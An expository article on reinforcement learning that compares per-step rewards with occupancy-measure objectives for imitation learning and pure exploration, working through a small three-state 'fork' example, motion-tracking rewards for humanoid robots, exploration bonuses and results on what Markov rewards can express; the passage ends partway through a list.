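# Imitation learning and pure exploration: per-step rewards and occupancy-measure objectives

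## Rewards, policies and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Designers usually specify the agent's goal with a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to every step. The agent then searches for the way of behaving that collects the most reward over time.

Some problems come without a reward for each step. In imitation learning, the agent should learn to behave like an expert from recordings of the expert at work, but nobody has written down what the expert was trying to achieve. In pure exploration, there is no task yet, and the agent should visit as much of its environment as it can. Both goals concern where the agent spends its time, so researchers often state them in terms of the occupancy measure, a table of how often a way of behaving leads to each situation and choice. Ordinary reinforcement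 learning can use the same table, so people who disagree about rewards can all work with it.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a) (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution μ gives the probability of each state at time 0. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent. Here, the sets of states and actions are finite.

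A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In general, the choice can depend on the entire history so far. Under a memoryless policy, it depends only on the current state, so a table of probabilities π(a|s) describes the policy completely.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Stanford's *RL Basics* course notes, it keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite and gives the agent a rough horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is ten steps. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value, and one fifty steps away counts for about 0.5%.

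The RL Theory lecture notes suggest choosing γ by deciding how far ahead the agent needs to look and working backwards, but they also acknowledge that a discounted sum may not match the real problem. Alternatives include using a fixed number of steps or the long-run average reward per step.

From here on, "return" means the return multiplied by 1−γ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 at every step then has a return of 1 instead of 10. The scaling doesn't change how policies rank.

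### The fork

A simple example is an MDP with three states, START, A and B. The agent begins in START and can go to A or B. Either move succeeds with certainty, and the agent then stays where it is forever. The discount factor is 0.9. A policy is determined by a single number p, the probability that the agent goes to A.

There is also an expert, who goes to A 70% of the time. The expert's reason is unspecified, as it usually is in real recordings.

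### The occupancy measure

The discounted occupancy measure of a policy π assigns to each state-action pair the number

d(s,a) = (1−γ) × the sum over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the last factor is the probability that an agent following π is in s and takes a at time t. Adding up d(s,a) over the actions gives the state occupancy d(s).

There is a helpful way to picture this. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, and Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, read them as a geometric distribution over time. Suppose that at every step there is a 10% chance that someone walks in and looks at what the agent is doing, after which the run ends. Then d(s,a) is the probability that the visitor finds the agent in s, taking a. In the fork the visitor finds the agent in START only by walking in at time 0, which has probability 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to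 A or B according to p. So the state occupancy, in the order START, A, B, is

(0.1, 0.9p, 0.9(1−p)),

and for the expert it is (0.1, 0.63, 0.27). The full table has four entries, because START has two actions.

| State and action | Occupancy | Expert, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| START, go to A | 0.1p | 0.07 |
| START, go to B | 0.1(1−p) | 0.03 |
| A, stay | 0.9p | 0.63 |
| B, stay | 0.9(1−p) | 0.27 |

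The 63-to-27 split is an average over many runs. In any one run, the expert ends up entirely in A or entirely in B.

Conventions differ between papers. Belomestny and colleagues leave out the factor 1−γ, so their entries are expected discounted visit counts and sum to 10 in the fork instead of 1. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, and Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, keep the factor but print the sum as starting at t = 1. Taken literally, that would give START an occupancy of zero and the table a total of 0.9. Both papers also print equations for the achievable occupancies that include the time-0 term, so this looks like an indexing slip rather than a different definition. Zahavy and colleagues also treat the long-run average version, which does differ from the discounted one. The agent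 passes through START once and never returns, so the occupancy becomes (0, p, 1−p).

### Which occupancies an agent can achieve

Most tables of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 are not the occupancy of any policy. No agent in the fork can spend a third of its discounted time in each state, for instance, because START gets exactly 0.1 whatever the agent does. The general condition is a balance equation, one for each state s:

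d(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ × the sum over all pairs (s′,a′) of P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

The equation comes from splitting the visits to s into those at time 0 and the rest. Time 0 contributes (1−γ)μ(s). Every later visit comes from some pair (s′,a′) one step earlier, which leads to s with probability P(s|s′,a′), and the one-step delay multiplies the contribution by γ. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) uses the common name for these equations, the Bellman flow constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets them to mean that the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves.

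The expert's numbers pass the test. State A receives 0.9 × (0.07 + 0.63) = 0.63, and state B receives 0.9 × (0.03 + 0.27) = 0.27.

Summing the equations over all states gives total = (1−γ) + γ × total, whose only solution is 1, so the entries don't need a separate constraint that they add up to 1. Cevher (2025) makes the same point in his lecture slides. The fork has four unknown entries and three equations, which leaves one free number, p.

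Since the constraints are linear equations together with the requirement that no entry be negative, the achievable occupancies form a convex polytope: a flat-sided region with finitely many corners, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside. Convexity has a concrete meaning here. Hazan and colleagues describe an agent that picks one of several policies at random before the run begins and then sticks to it. The occupancy of this mixture is the weighted average of the separate occupancies. Send the agent to A for certain in 70% of runs and to B for certain in the other 30%, and the result is

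0.7 × (0.1, 0.9, 0) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0, 0.9) = (0.1, 0.63, 0.27),

the expert's occupancy again. The corners of the polytope belong to deterministic policies, those that never randomise. For the fork the whole polytope is a line segment, with "always A" at one end and "always B" at the other.

### From an occupancy back to a policy

The traffic runs in the other direction too. Given an achievable occupancy, the policy

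π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s)

produces it. From the expert's table, the probability of going to A is 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7, as it should be.

The formula is undefined where d(s) = 0, and an occupancy contains no information about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Any choice there leaves the occupancy unchanged, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) points out for problems with a fixed number of steps. Zahavy and colleagues adopt the convention that the policy chooses uniformly in such states. Viano and colleagues claim that each achievable occupancy has a unique memoryless policy, which is a little too strong because policies that differ only in unreached states have the same occupancy. Belomestny and colleagues state a one-to-one match only on the states that the agent can reach from its starting distribution, and even that holds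 only if the policy does reach them.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that for any policy, however it uses the past, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy. The division formula above gives this memoryless policy. According to RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, the memoryless policy depends on the starting distribution, so the two occupancies may differ if that distribution changes.

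An example from the same notes shows that two policies with the same occupancy can behave very differently. An agent starts in a first state, where at every step it can stay or leave for a second state, from which it cannot return. Take γ = 0.9 again, and suppose the agent tosses a coin once at the start, then stays for ever if it lands heads or leaves at once if it lands tails. The occupancy is 0.5 for "first state, stay", 0.05 for "first state, leave" and 0.45 for the second state. The formula gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy, which stays with probability 0.5 / 0.55 = 10/11 at every step in the first state. An agent following this policy is certain to leave eventually, while the coin-tosser stays for ever in half of its runs. Hazan and colleagues note that, in general, policies with memory can produce a richer set of distributions over runs, but no additional occupancies.

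### Return as a linear score

The occupancy measure contains everything needed to work out the expected return of a policy. The derivation takes three steps. Begin with the definition:

return = (1−γ) × the expected value of the sum over t of γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values (with infinitely many terms this needs bounded rewards and γ < 1, which hold here). The expected reward at time t is each pair's reward times the probability of that pair at time t. So

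return = (1−γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × the sum over (s,a) of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a).

Now swap the two sums and collect everything that multiplies r(s,a). What has gathered there is exactly the definition of d(s,a), and therefore

return = the sum over (s,a) of r(s,a) d(s,a).

The return no longer depends explicitly on time. A reward function assigns a weight to each state-action pair, and the return is the sum of the occupancies multiplied by these weights. In the fork, let staying in A give a reward of x per step, staying in B a reward of y, and the first move a reward of 0. The return is then 0.9xp + 0.9y(1−p), which is linear in p. With x = 1 and y = 0, the expert's return is 0.63.

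The score is linear in the occupancy but generally not in the policy. The fork example doesn't show this because its agent makes only one real choice, whereas the agent in the two-state example chooses repeatedly. If that agent stays with probability q at every step, the occupancy of staying is (1−γ)q / (1−γq), which for γ = 0.9 is 0 at q = 0, about 0.09 at q = 0.5, and 1 at q = 1. With a reward of 1 for staying and ½ for everything else, an agent that always leaves scores 0.5 and one that always stays scores 1. The agent with q = 0.5 scores about 0.55, well below the 0.75 it would score if the score were linear in q. Maximising the score is therefore a nonlinear problem over policies but a linear program over occupancies, since it means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

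An occupancy objective is any function of the occupancy measure d that the agent is meant to maximize or minimize. An ordinary reward gives a linear function of d, but an occupancy objective can also be nonlinear. Imitation and pure exploration can both be stated naturally as occupancy objectives.

### Imitation: distance from an expert

Viano and colleagues set up imitation learning as an MDP whose cost (a reward with the sign reversed) is unknown to the learner. The learner gets a finite number of finite-length recordings of the expert acting in the environment. The expert need not be optimal. The aim is to find a policy that does at least as well as the expert under the unknown cost. Because return is linear in occupancy, two policies with the same occupancy have the same return under every reward r(s,a). A learner that matches the expert's occupancy therefore also matches the expert's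 return, even without knowing the cost.

To match, the learner needs a measure of mismatch. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions d and e,

KL(d‖e) = the sum over x of d(x) log( d(x) / e(x) ).

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, a learner that goes to A half the time has a divergence from the expert, over states, of

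0.1 log(0.1/0.1) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.63) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.27) = 0 − 0.151 + 0.230 ≈ 0.078.

The figure is 0.087 over state-action pairs, the usual choice in imitation learning, because the two moves out of START also count.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For a learner that always goes to A, KL(d‖e) is 0.321, but KL(e‖d) is infinite because the expert visits B and the learner never does.

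In practice the learner can only estimate e from the recordings. Ten recordings of the fork's expert contain exactly seven trips to A only about 27% of the time.

### Exploration: spread over the states

Hazan and colleagues begin from an agent in an environment with no reward signal and ask what it could usefully learn to do. One answer is to find a policy whose visits spread over the states as evenly as possible. Entropy measures the spread:

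H(d) = − the sum over s of d(s) log d(s).

State entropy is the entropy of the state occupancy. It is zero when one state has all the weight and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of states, when all states have equal weight. The expert's state entropy is 0.230 + 0.291 + 0.354 ≈ 0.875.

| p | State occupancy (START, A, B) | State entropy | KL(d‖e), over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.325 | 0.321 |
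| 0.7 | (0.1, 0.63, 0.27) | 0.875 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.949 | 0.078 |
| 0 | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0.325 | 1.084 |

Three equally visited states would have an entropy of log 3, about 1.099. The fork fixes the occupancy of START at 0.1, so the highest entropy any agent can reach is 0.949, at p = 0.5.

Besides entropy, Hazan and colleagues consider scoring coverage by the divergence KL(d‖Q) from a chosen target distribution Q. With a uniform Q, minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising entropy, since KL(d‖Q) is then log 3 − H(d) in the fork. They also consider minimising the reverse, KL(Q‖d), and suggest that with a uniform Q this may push harder towards even coverage. The fork supports this suggestion, because an agent that never visits B still has an entropy of 0.325 but receives an infinite penalty under the reversed measure.

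## The case for writing a per-step reward

State entropy and the distance from an expert are both nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure, but many researchers would rather keep ordinary per-step rewards. They argue partly from theory, since every goal that meets certain conditions can provably be expressed as a reward. They also argue from results, since hand-written rewards have been used to train humanoid robots to dance and have helped agents get through video games where earlier methods had failed.

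### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its abilities, including imitation, serve to maximise reward. In one of their examples, a squirrel whose only reward is food still has to see, climb and remember where it buried its nuts. On this view nobody has to specify imitation or exploration, because an agent will copy others or explore whenever that leads to more reward.

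This is little help to a designer who starts without a reward. Sutton's hypothesis is more relevant because it implies that a suitable reward exists for these goals too.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* when a per-step reward can express a goal. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). Running a policy in an environment produces a lottery, so the ranking also applies to policies. Two policies that produce the same lottery rank equally, even if they would act differently in states that neither reaches.

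A ranking corresponds to a reward if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty.

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one ranks at least as high as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
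- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four guarantee a utility function u, which gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. The fifth breaks the utility up into rewards. Write t·A for lottery A with step t in front. The axiom then becomes

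u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t) u(B).

The left side doesn't involve B and the right side doesn't involve A, so both must equal some number that depends only on t. Call it r(t). For every history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is a discounted sum of per-step rewards. Because the discount can vary from step to step, the same theorem covers discounted, episodic and average-reward problems.

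Without the fifth axiom, the designer can still define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u, but this reward may depend on the entire history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. In one example, there are two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts any policy that chooses different actions in the two states. Bowling and colleagues explain that this goal violates the fifth axiom because the better action in the second state depends on the choice in the first. An ordinary reward can express the goal if the state also records that choice. Coverage is similar, since a visit to a room is worth more to an agent that hasn't been there yet.

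State entropy also violates independence. In the fork, "always A" and "always B" both have an entropy of 0.325. Independence implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either, but the coin toss has an entropy of 0.949.

Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in problems that maximise one reward while keeping another above a limit, and conclude that such problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. A defender of rewards could say the same about maximising entropy. Perhaps people want evenly spread visits only as a way to get a map or data for later tasks. But *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to exclude goals whose values can't be compared or traded against each other.

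The theorem comes with an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from the ranking. But the designer needs the ranking first, and recordings of an expert don't provide one, so in practice people write the reward themselves.

### A motion-tracking reward, term by term

The best-developed imitation rewards come from character animation. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to reproduce short clips of movement, mostly from motion capture. Thirty times a second, the character earns a reward for being close to the clip's pose at that moment:

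reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × velocity + 0.15 × end effectors + 0.1 × centre of mass.

The end effectors are the hands and feet. Each term equals 1 when the match is perfect and falls towards 0 as the squared error grows.

| Term | Formula | Example error | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose (joint angles) | exp(−2 × squared error) | one joint off by 0.5 radians (29°) | 0.61 |
| Velocity (of the joints) | exp(−0.1 × squared error) | one joint off by 1 radian per second | 0.90 |
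| End effectors | exp(−40 × squared error) | one hand off by 10 cm | 0.67 |
| Centre of mass | exp(−10 × squared error) | off by 10 cm | 0.90 |

A character with all four errors at once receives a reward of about 0.68 for that step. The multipliers inside the exponentials matter as much as the weights outside them. When a hand is half a metre out of place, the end-effector term is about 0.00005, and moving the hand 10 cm closer barely changes the reward.

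The target pose changes with time, so Peng and colleagues add to the state a phase variable that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. Without it, the agent couldn't tell whether a standing pose comes before or after a backflip. Once the state includes the phase, the reward is a fixed function of the current state and action throughout training.

Tracking can also reproduce the expert's 70–30 split at the fork. No fixed reward on the fork's states and actions can single out that split as the best policy, because the return is linear in p. With tracking, the designer can instead give the agent one recording at a time and reward it for going where that recording went. If 70% of the recordings go to A, then 70% of the runs will too. The split then comes from the choice of recordings, which someone has to keep supplying.

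Peng and colleagues used the same four reward weights for 24 humanoid skills, a simulated Atlas robot, a dinosaur and a dragon. The humanoid's return, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.985 for walking, 0.729 for a backflip and 0.485 for a frontflip.

A high return doesn't prove that the character has learned the skill, though. The training also relied on two devices outside the reward. Episodes started at random points in the clip, and they ended as soon as, for example, the torso or head hit the ground. In a separate comparison, removing the random starts only lowered the backflip return from 0.791 to 0.730, but the character made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of doing a backflip. Removing the early endings lowered the return to 0.379.

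Rewards are practical partly because designers can add them together. A character trained only to imitate a baseball pitch hit a randomly placed target in 5% of trials. With an added reward for hitting the target, it succeeded in 75%. With the target reward alone, it succeeded in 93%, but it did so by running to the target with the ball.

### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same formula on physical robots. It rewards the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts, all with equal weight, and adds only three penalties, for joint-limit violations, jerky actions and self-collisions. A single set of hyperparameters covers movements as different as sprints, jumping spins and cartwheels.

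*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) uses a reward with eight tracking terms and four penalties. Every policy in the study completed all 1,024 test motions in simulation without falling. Under the standard configuration, key body parts were on average 4.4 cm from their targets, and the policy worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The study varied six other design choices but used the same reward throughout, so it can't show how much the reward weights matter.

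Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for this approach in *SONIC*. They trained a network of 42 million parameters on 611 hours of motion, about 100 million frames. In simulation, it followed 99.6% of clips from types of movement absent from the training data, and the real robot completed 123 of 124 sequences. Success meant keeping the heights of the root, hands and feet within 25 cm of the reference, so the robot did not have to follow the recorded path across the floor.

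They attribute this to every frame providing an explicit target, which keeps the training signal informative as the dataset grows. Other methods instead train a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the agent's movements from recorded ones, and use its output as the reward. They argue that more varied data makes the discriminator's task harder and that the agent then tends to collapse onto a few behaviours. They cite earlier papers for this claim, but their own comparisons are with other trackers and a controller built for walking. At commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second, their robot stayed up in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 for the walking controller.

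Motion tracking still requires some manual reward engineering, although Luo and colleagues also describe it as free of that work. Their reward has tracking and penalty terms, and they started from the well-tuned settings of Liao and colleagues. But they don't have to design a new reward for each skill, which saves a lot of work, and the latest research extends this saving to different bodies. *MimicAll* (2026) trains one policy on 4,096 body variants from 16 humanoid families. In 30-second tests, the policy tracked motions successfully 98.3% of the time on sampled training bodies and 93.5% on unfamiliar variants from the same families.

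### Where the hand work remains

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the similarity measure and set its weights carefully. The penalties need tuning too. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman give joint-limit violations a weight of −10, jerky actions −0.1, and foot forces above 300 newtons −0.0005. *AMP* (2021), an early discriminator method for animation, was motivated by the difficulty of finding one error measure that works for every skill.

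The designer also has to choose the tolerances. In the usual form exp(−error²/σ²), a body part 30 cm out of place scores 0.37 when σ is 30 cm. When σ is 10 cm it scores 0.0001, and an untrained agent learns almost nothing from the term. But with σ at 30 cm, an error of 3 cm already scores 0.99, so the agent gains little by reducing it further. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) therefore starts with a large σ and shrinks it on a schedule, so the same pose gets a lower reward late in training than at the start.

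Exact tracking can also be the wrong goal. Some reference movements would make a robot fall, and a remote operator may produce one at any moment. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) lowers all the tracking weights when the reference looks unbalanced, and adds a separate reward for stability.

In Peng and colleagues' work, the phase also advances at a constant rate. A character that stumbles loses reward if it takes an extra half-second to recover, because the reference clip keeps playing.

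Some of this tuning can be automated. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell a list of tracking errors from a list of zeros, and uses its output as the reward. As the agent improves, the discriminator becomes stricter and focuses on the remaining errors. This replaces the hand-set weights with learned ones, but people still choose which errors to include, and the reward now changes during training. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) warns that adversarial training, in which the agent and the discriminator learn against each other, has reliability problems of its own.

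### A constant reward for imitation

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), short for soft Q imitation learning, uses no error terms. It gives a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's recordings and 0 to every step the learner takes. The algorithm trains on equal numbers of both and estimates the long-run reward of each action. An agent that only copied the expert's actions would have no guidance after straying from the recorded states, but a SQIL agent learns to return to them because the rewards are there. In the original experiments, which included Atari games and simulated robots, the method outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with a leading discriminator method.

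The two numbers never change, but they belong to the data rather than to a state-action pair. The same pair can earn 1 in a recording and 0 in the learner's own experience. Suppose the recorded steps follow the expert's occupancy e and the learner's steps follow d. With equal numbers of each, the average reward for a pair is

e(s,a) / (e(s,a) + d(s,a)).

In the fork, consider a learner that always goes to A. Staying in A then has an average reward of 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.9) = 0.41, while staying in B has an average reward of 1, because only the expert does it. This pushes the learner towards B. Once the two occupancies match, every pair averages 0.5 and the push disappears. So SQIL looks like the simplest possible fixed reward, but what the learner sees on average is a moving reward that depends on its own visits. (In practice the learner's data also include steps from earlier policies, so the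 average lags behind.)

### Bonuses for rarely visited states

In pure exploration there is no clip to follow. The usual substitute is an intrinsic bonus, a reward that the agent computes for itself. The simplest version counts visits and gives

bonus = 1/√N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics: the error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as observations accumulate. After 90 visits to A and 10 to B, the bonus is 0.11 in A and 0.32 in B, so the agent has a reason to go to B. Some count bonuses are also gradients of an occupancy objective.

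Counting fails when states almost never repeat exactly, as with images. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) dealt with this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* by inferring a pseudo-count from a model that estimates the probability of each image. Let the model's probability for an image be ρ before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, they would equal N/n and (N+1)/(n+1), where n is the total number of observations. Solving for N gives

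N = ρ(1−ρ′) / (ρ′−ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9 visits. For a familiar image, one more observation barely changes the probability, so the pseudo-count is large and the bonus is small.

The standard test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb past several hazards to reach a key before scoring any points. After 50 million frames, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus had reached 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus.

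Burda, Edwards and colleagues replaced the probability model with a simpler device in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). One neural network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output, and the bonus is the prediction error, which is small for familiar images and large for new ones. On Montezuma's Revenge this agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall!, another game with sparse rewards, it did not score above zero.

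### Noise, fading and the choice of state

Many curiosity methods predict the next observation from the current one and use the error as a bonus. These methods fail when the agent finds a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture and the bonus stays high for as long as it watches. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) reviews this problem and a common remedy, which is to reward improvement in prediction rather than error. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network. This removes part of the problem, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, and the trained network can learn it. But a screen that keeps producing new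 images can still attract the agent.

Li also trained agents on standard tasks with their rewards hidden. Agents given only a random-network novelty bonus averaged 62 points on a pole-balancing task, compared with 9 for agents given no reward. On a taxi task, the bonus lowered the average from −772 to −1,283. These results suggest that rewarding novelty helps with some tasks and hurts with others, but they are baselines in a single-author preprint that promotes a different method, and the bonus was not designed to measure performance on the taxi task.

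When there is also a task reward, someone has to balance it against the exploration bonus and decide when the bonus should fade. A count bonus fades by itself, though not necessarily at the right speed. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary algorithms to set the schedule. The agent received the task reward and three extra rewards whose weights varied during training: the 1/√N(s) bonus, a reward for changing its state, and a reward for being near the goal. The paper used four algorithms to search for good schedules, then tested the best schedule from each in ten training runs.

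On a small grid world with a key and a locked door, all four schedules beat the task reward alone, which scored 0.668, and the best reached 0.744. On a second task, one schedule scored 0.902 against 0.871 for the task reward. Two others averaged 0.266 and scored zero in seven of their ten runs. The search had evaluated every candidate on a single training run, so it could easily have picked schedules that scored well by chance.

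The experiment also shows how much depends on the definition of a state. For the visit counts, the state includes whether a door is open or closed. For the state-change reward, it leaves out doors but includes the direction the agent faces, so an agent could collect that reward at every step by turning on the spot.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues doesn't directly support most bonuses, because they change over time. The theorem gives a step the same reward every time it occurs, but the bonus for the hundredth visit to a room is a tenth of the bonus for the first. A designer can make the reward fixed again by storing all the visit counts in the state, since 1/√N(s) is then an ordinary function of that larger state. But the fork's three states are then replaced by a separate state for every possible record of visits, and the agent never meets the same record twice.

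### Rewards written by language models

A language model can do some of the work of writing a reward, which partly answers the objection that rewards are laborious to write. In *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023), GPT-4 took the code of a simulated environment and a task description as input and wrote several reward functions as programs. The system trained an agent on each, then gave GPT-4 the results to generate improved versions. Across 29 environments, the final rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of tasks. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) applied the approach to touch-based manipulation. A real four-fingered hand trained with rewards from a language model rotated objects faster and more stably than one trained with a carefully tuned human-written reward.

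These systems can choose the terms, weights and tolerances, but they need many training runs, usually in a simulator, and a separate score to choose the best candidate reward. That score is easy to define for rotating an object. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's evolutionary search also used a task score to choose among candidate rewards, and its failures on the second task show the risk of choosing candidates from too few runs.

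Imitation and pure exploration don't come with a score for choosing among candidate rewards. For imitation, the designer has to measure how closely each trained agent resembles the expert. For exploration, the designer might count the states each agent reaches or compute the entropy of its state visits. The language model then writes the per-step reward, but a measure of matching or coverage guides it.

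## The case for scoring the whole visitation distribution

No fixed reward can make an even split of visits, or the expert's 70–30 split, the single best choice for the agent in the fork. The return is linear in the occupancy, so it can't have its only maximum between the two extremes. An objective that scores the whole occupancy measure can have its maximum at any split.

### Why no fixed reward singles out a mixture

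A reward on the fork consists of four numbers: u for going to A, v for going to B, x for staying in A and y for staying in B. Multiplying each by its occupancy and collecting the terms in p gives

return = (0.1v + 0.9y) + gp, where g = 0.1(u − v) + 0.9(x − y).

The best policy is p = 1 if the slope g is positive and p = 0 if it is negative. If g is zero, every policy has the same return, so the 70% expert and an agent that never visits B are both optimal. No choice of the four numbers makes p = 0.5 or p = 0.7 better than all the alternatives.

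State entropy is a curve:

H = 0.325 + 0.9 × (−p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)).

It equals 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms) at either end and rises to its only maximum, 0.949 nats, at p = 0.5.

### Scoring whole histories

Perhaps the reward is just too short-sighted, and a score for the entire history would do better. In the fork it doesn't. Only two histories are possible, one that ends in A and one that ends in B. Whatever scores a designer gives them, the expected score is

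p × (score of the A history) + (1−p) × (score of the B history),

which is another straight line. Adding a memory to the state fails for the same reason, because the agent makes its only choice before it has anything to remember. A memory that survives from one run to the next would help. The designer could then pay the agent for going wherever it did not go last time. But this joins many runs into one long decision process, and the agent learns to alternate between A and B instead of randomising.

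*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal and proves a general version of this limit. One of its examples is the goal of making some history happen with at least a given probability, with no credit for exceeding it. In the fork, this could mean going to A in at least half of all runs. All policies with p ≥ 0.5 should then tie and beat the rest. But the expected score is a straight line in p, so if it is flat above 0.5 it is flat everywhere, and no score for histories can express the goal. A designer can express it by averaging the return over runs and then applying a threshold.

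For memoryless policies, an occupancy objective can express any numerical goal that depends only on the distribution over histories, though the objective may be awkward to optimise. This is because two memoryless policies have the same occupancy exactly when they produce the same distribution over histories. The result does not extend to policies with memory, which can share an occupancy and still produce different distributions over histories.

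Occupancy objectives have limits too. They can't rank two policies that differ only in states neither of them reaches. No single number, however computed, can represent every priority rule of the form "first maximise this, then use that to break ties". Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, and they leave the trade-off for later work.

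### The general result

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some MDP and some convex function f of the occupancy, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancies as f.

1. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. The return is linear over the polytope of achievable occupancies, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners belong to deterministic policies.
2. For some choices of f, no deterministic policy is optimal. Negative state entropy is one. In the fork, both deterministic policies have an entropy of 0.325, well short of 0.949.

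Such cases exist by the lemma, but coverage sometimes has a deterministic solution. If the rooms form a ring and the agent can always walk to the next one, an agent that always moves forward visits every room equally often in the long run. A reward of 1 for each step forward makes that policy optimal.

Knowing the solution doesn't remove the obstacle either. At the even split, entropy has the same slope in the direction of A as in the direction of B, so using those slopes as a reward gives both rooms the same reward, and every p earns the same return. Zahavy and colleagues get around this with a sequence of changing rewards.

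An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes exactly which sets of policies a fixed reward can make optimal. Each set is defined by choosing at least one allowed action in every state, and it contains all policies that use only allowed actions, in any proportions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others makes that set optimal. Conversely, under any given reward, the allowed actions in each state are those with the highest long-run value.

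At START, the allowed set is "A" if the slope is positive, "B" if it is negative, and "both" if it is zero. Skalse and Abate use rock–paper–scissors as their example. A reward can make playing each move a third of the time optimal only if it makes every other policy optimal too, including "always rock".

### Three kinds of task, and a test

Randomised behaviour isn't the only difficulty. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers deterministic policies only and still finds tasks that no Markov reward captures. It defines a task in three ways:

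- **A set of acceptable policies:** all the policies in the set should be optimal, and all others worse.
- **An ordering of policies:** the designer ranks some or all of the policies, and their returns should follow that ranking.
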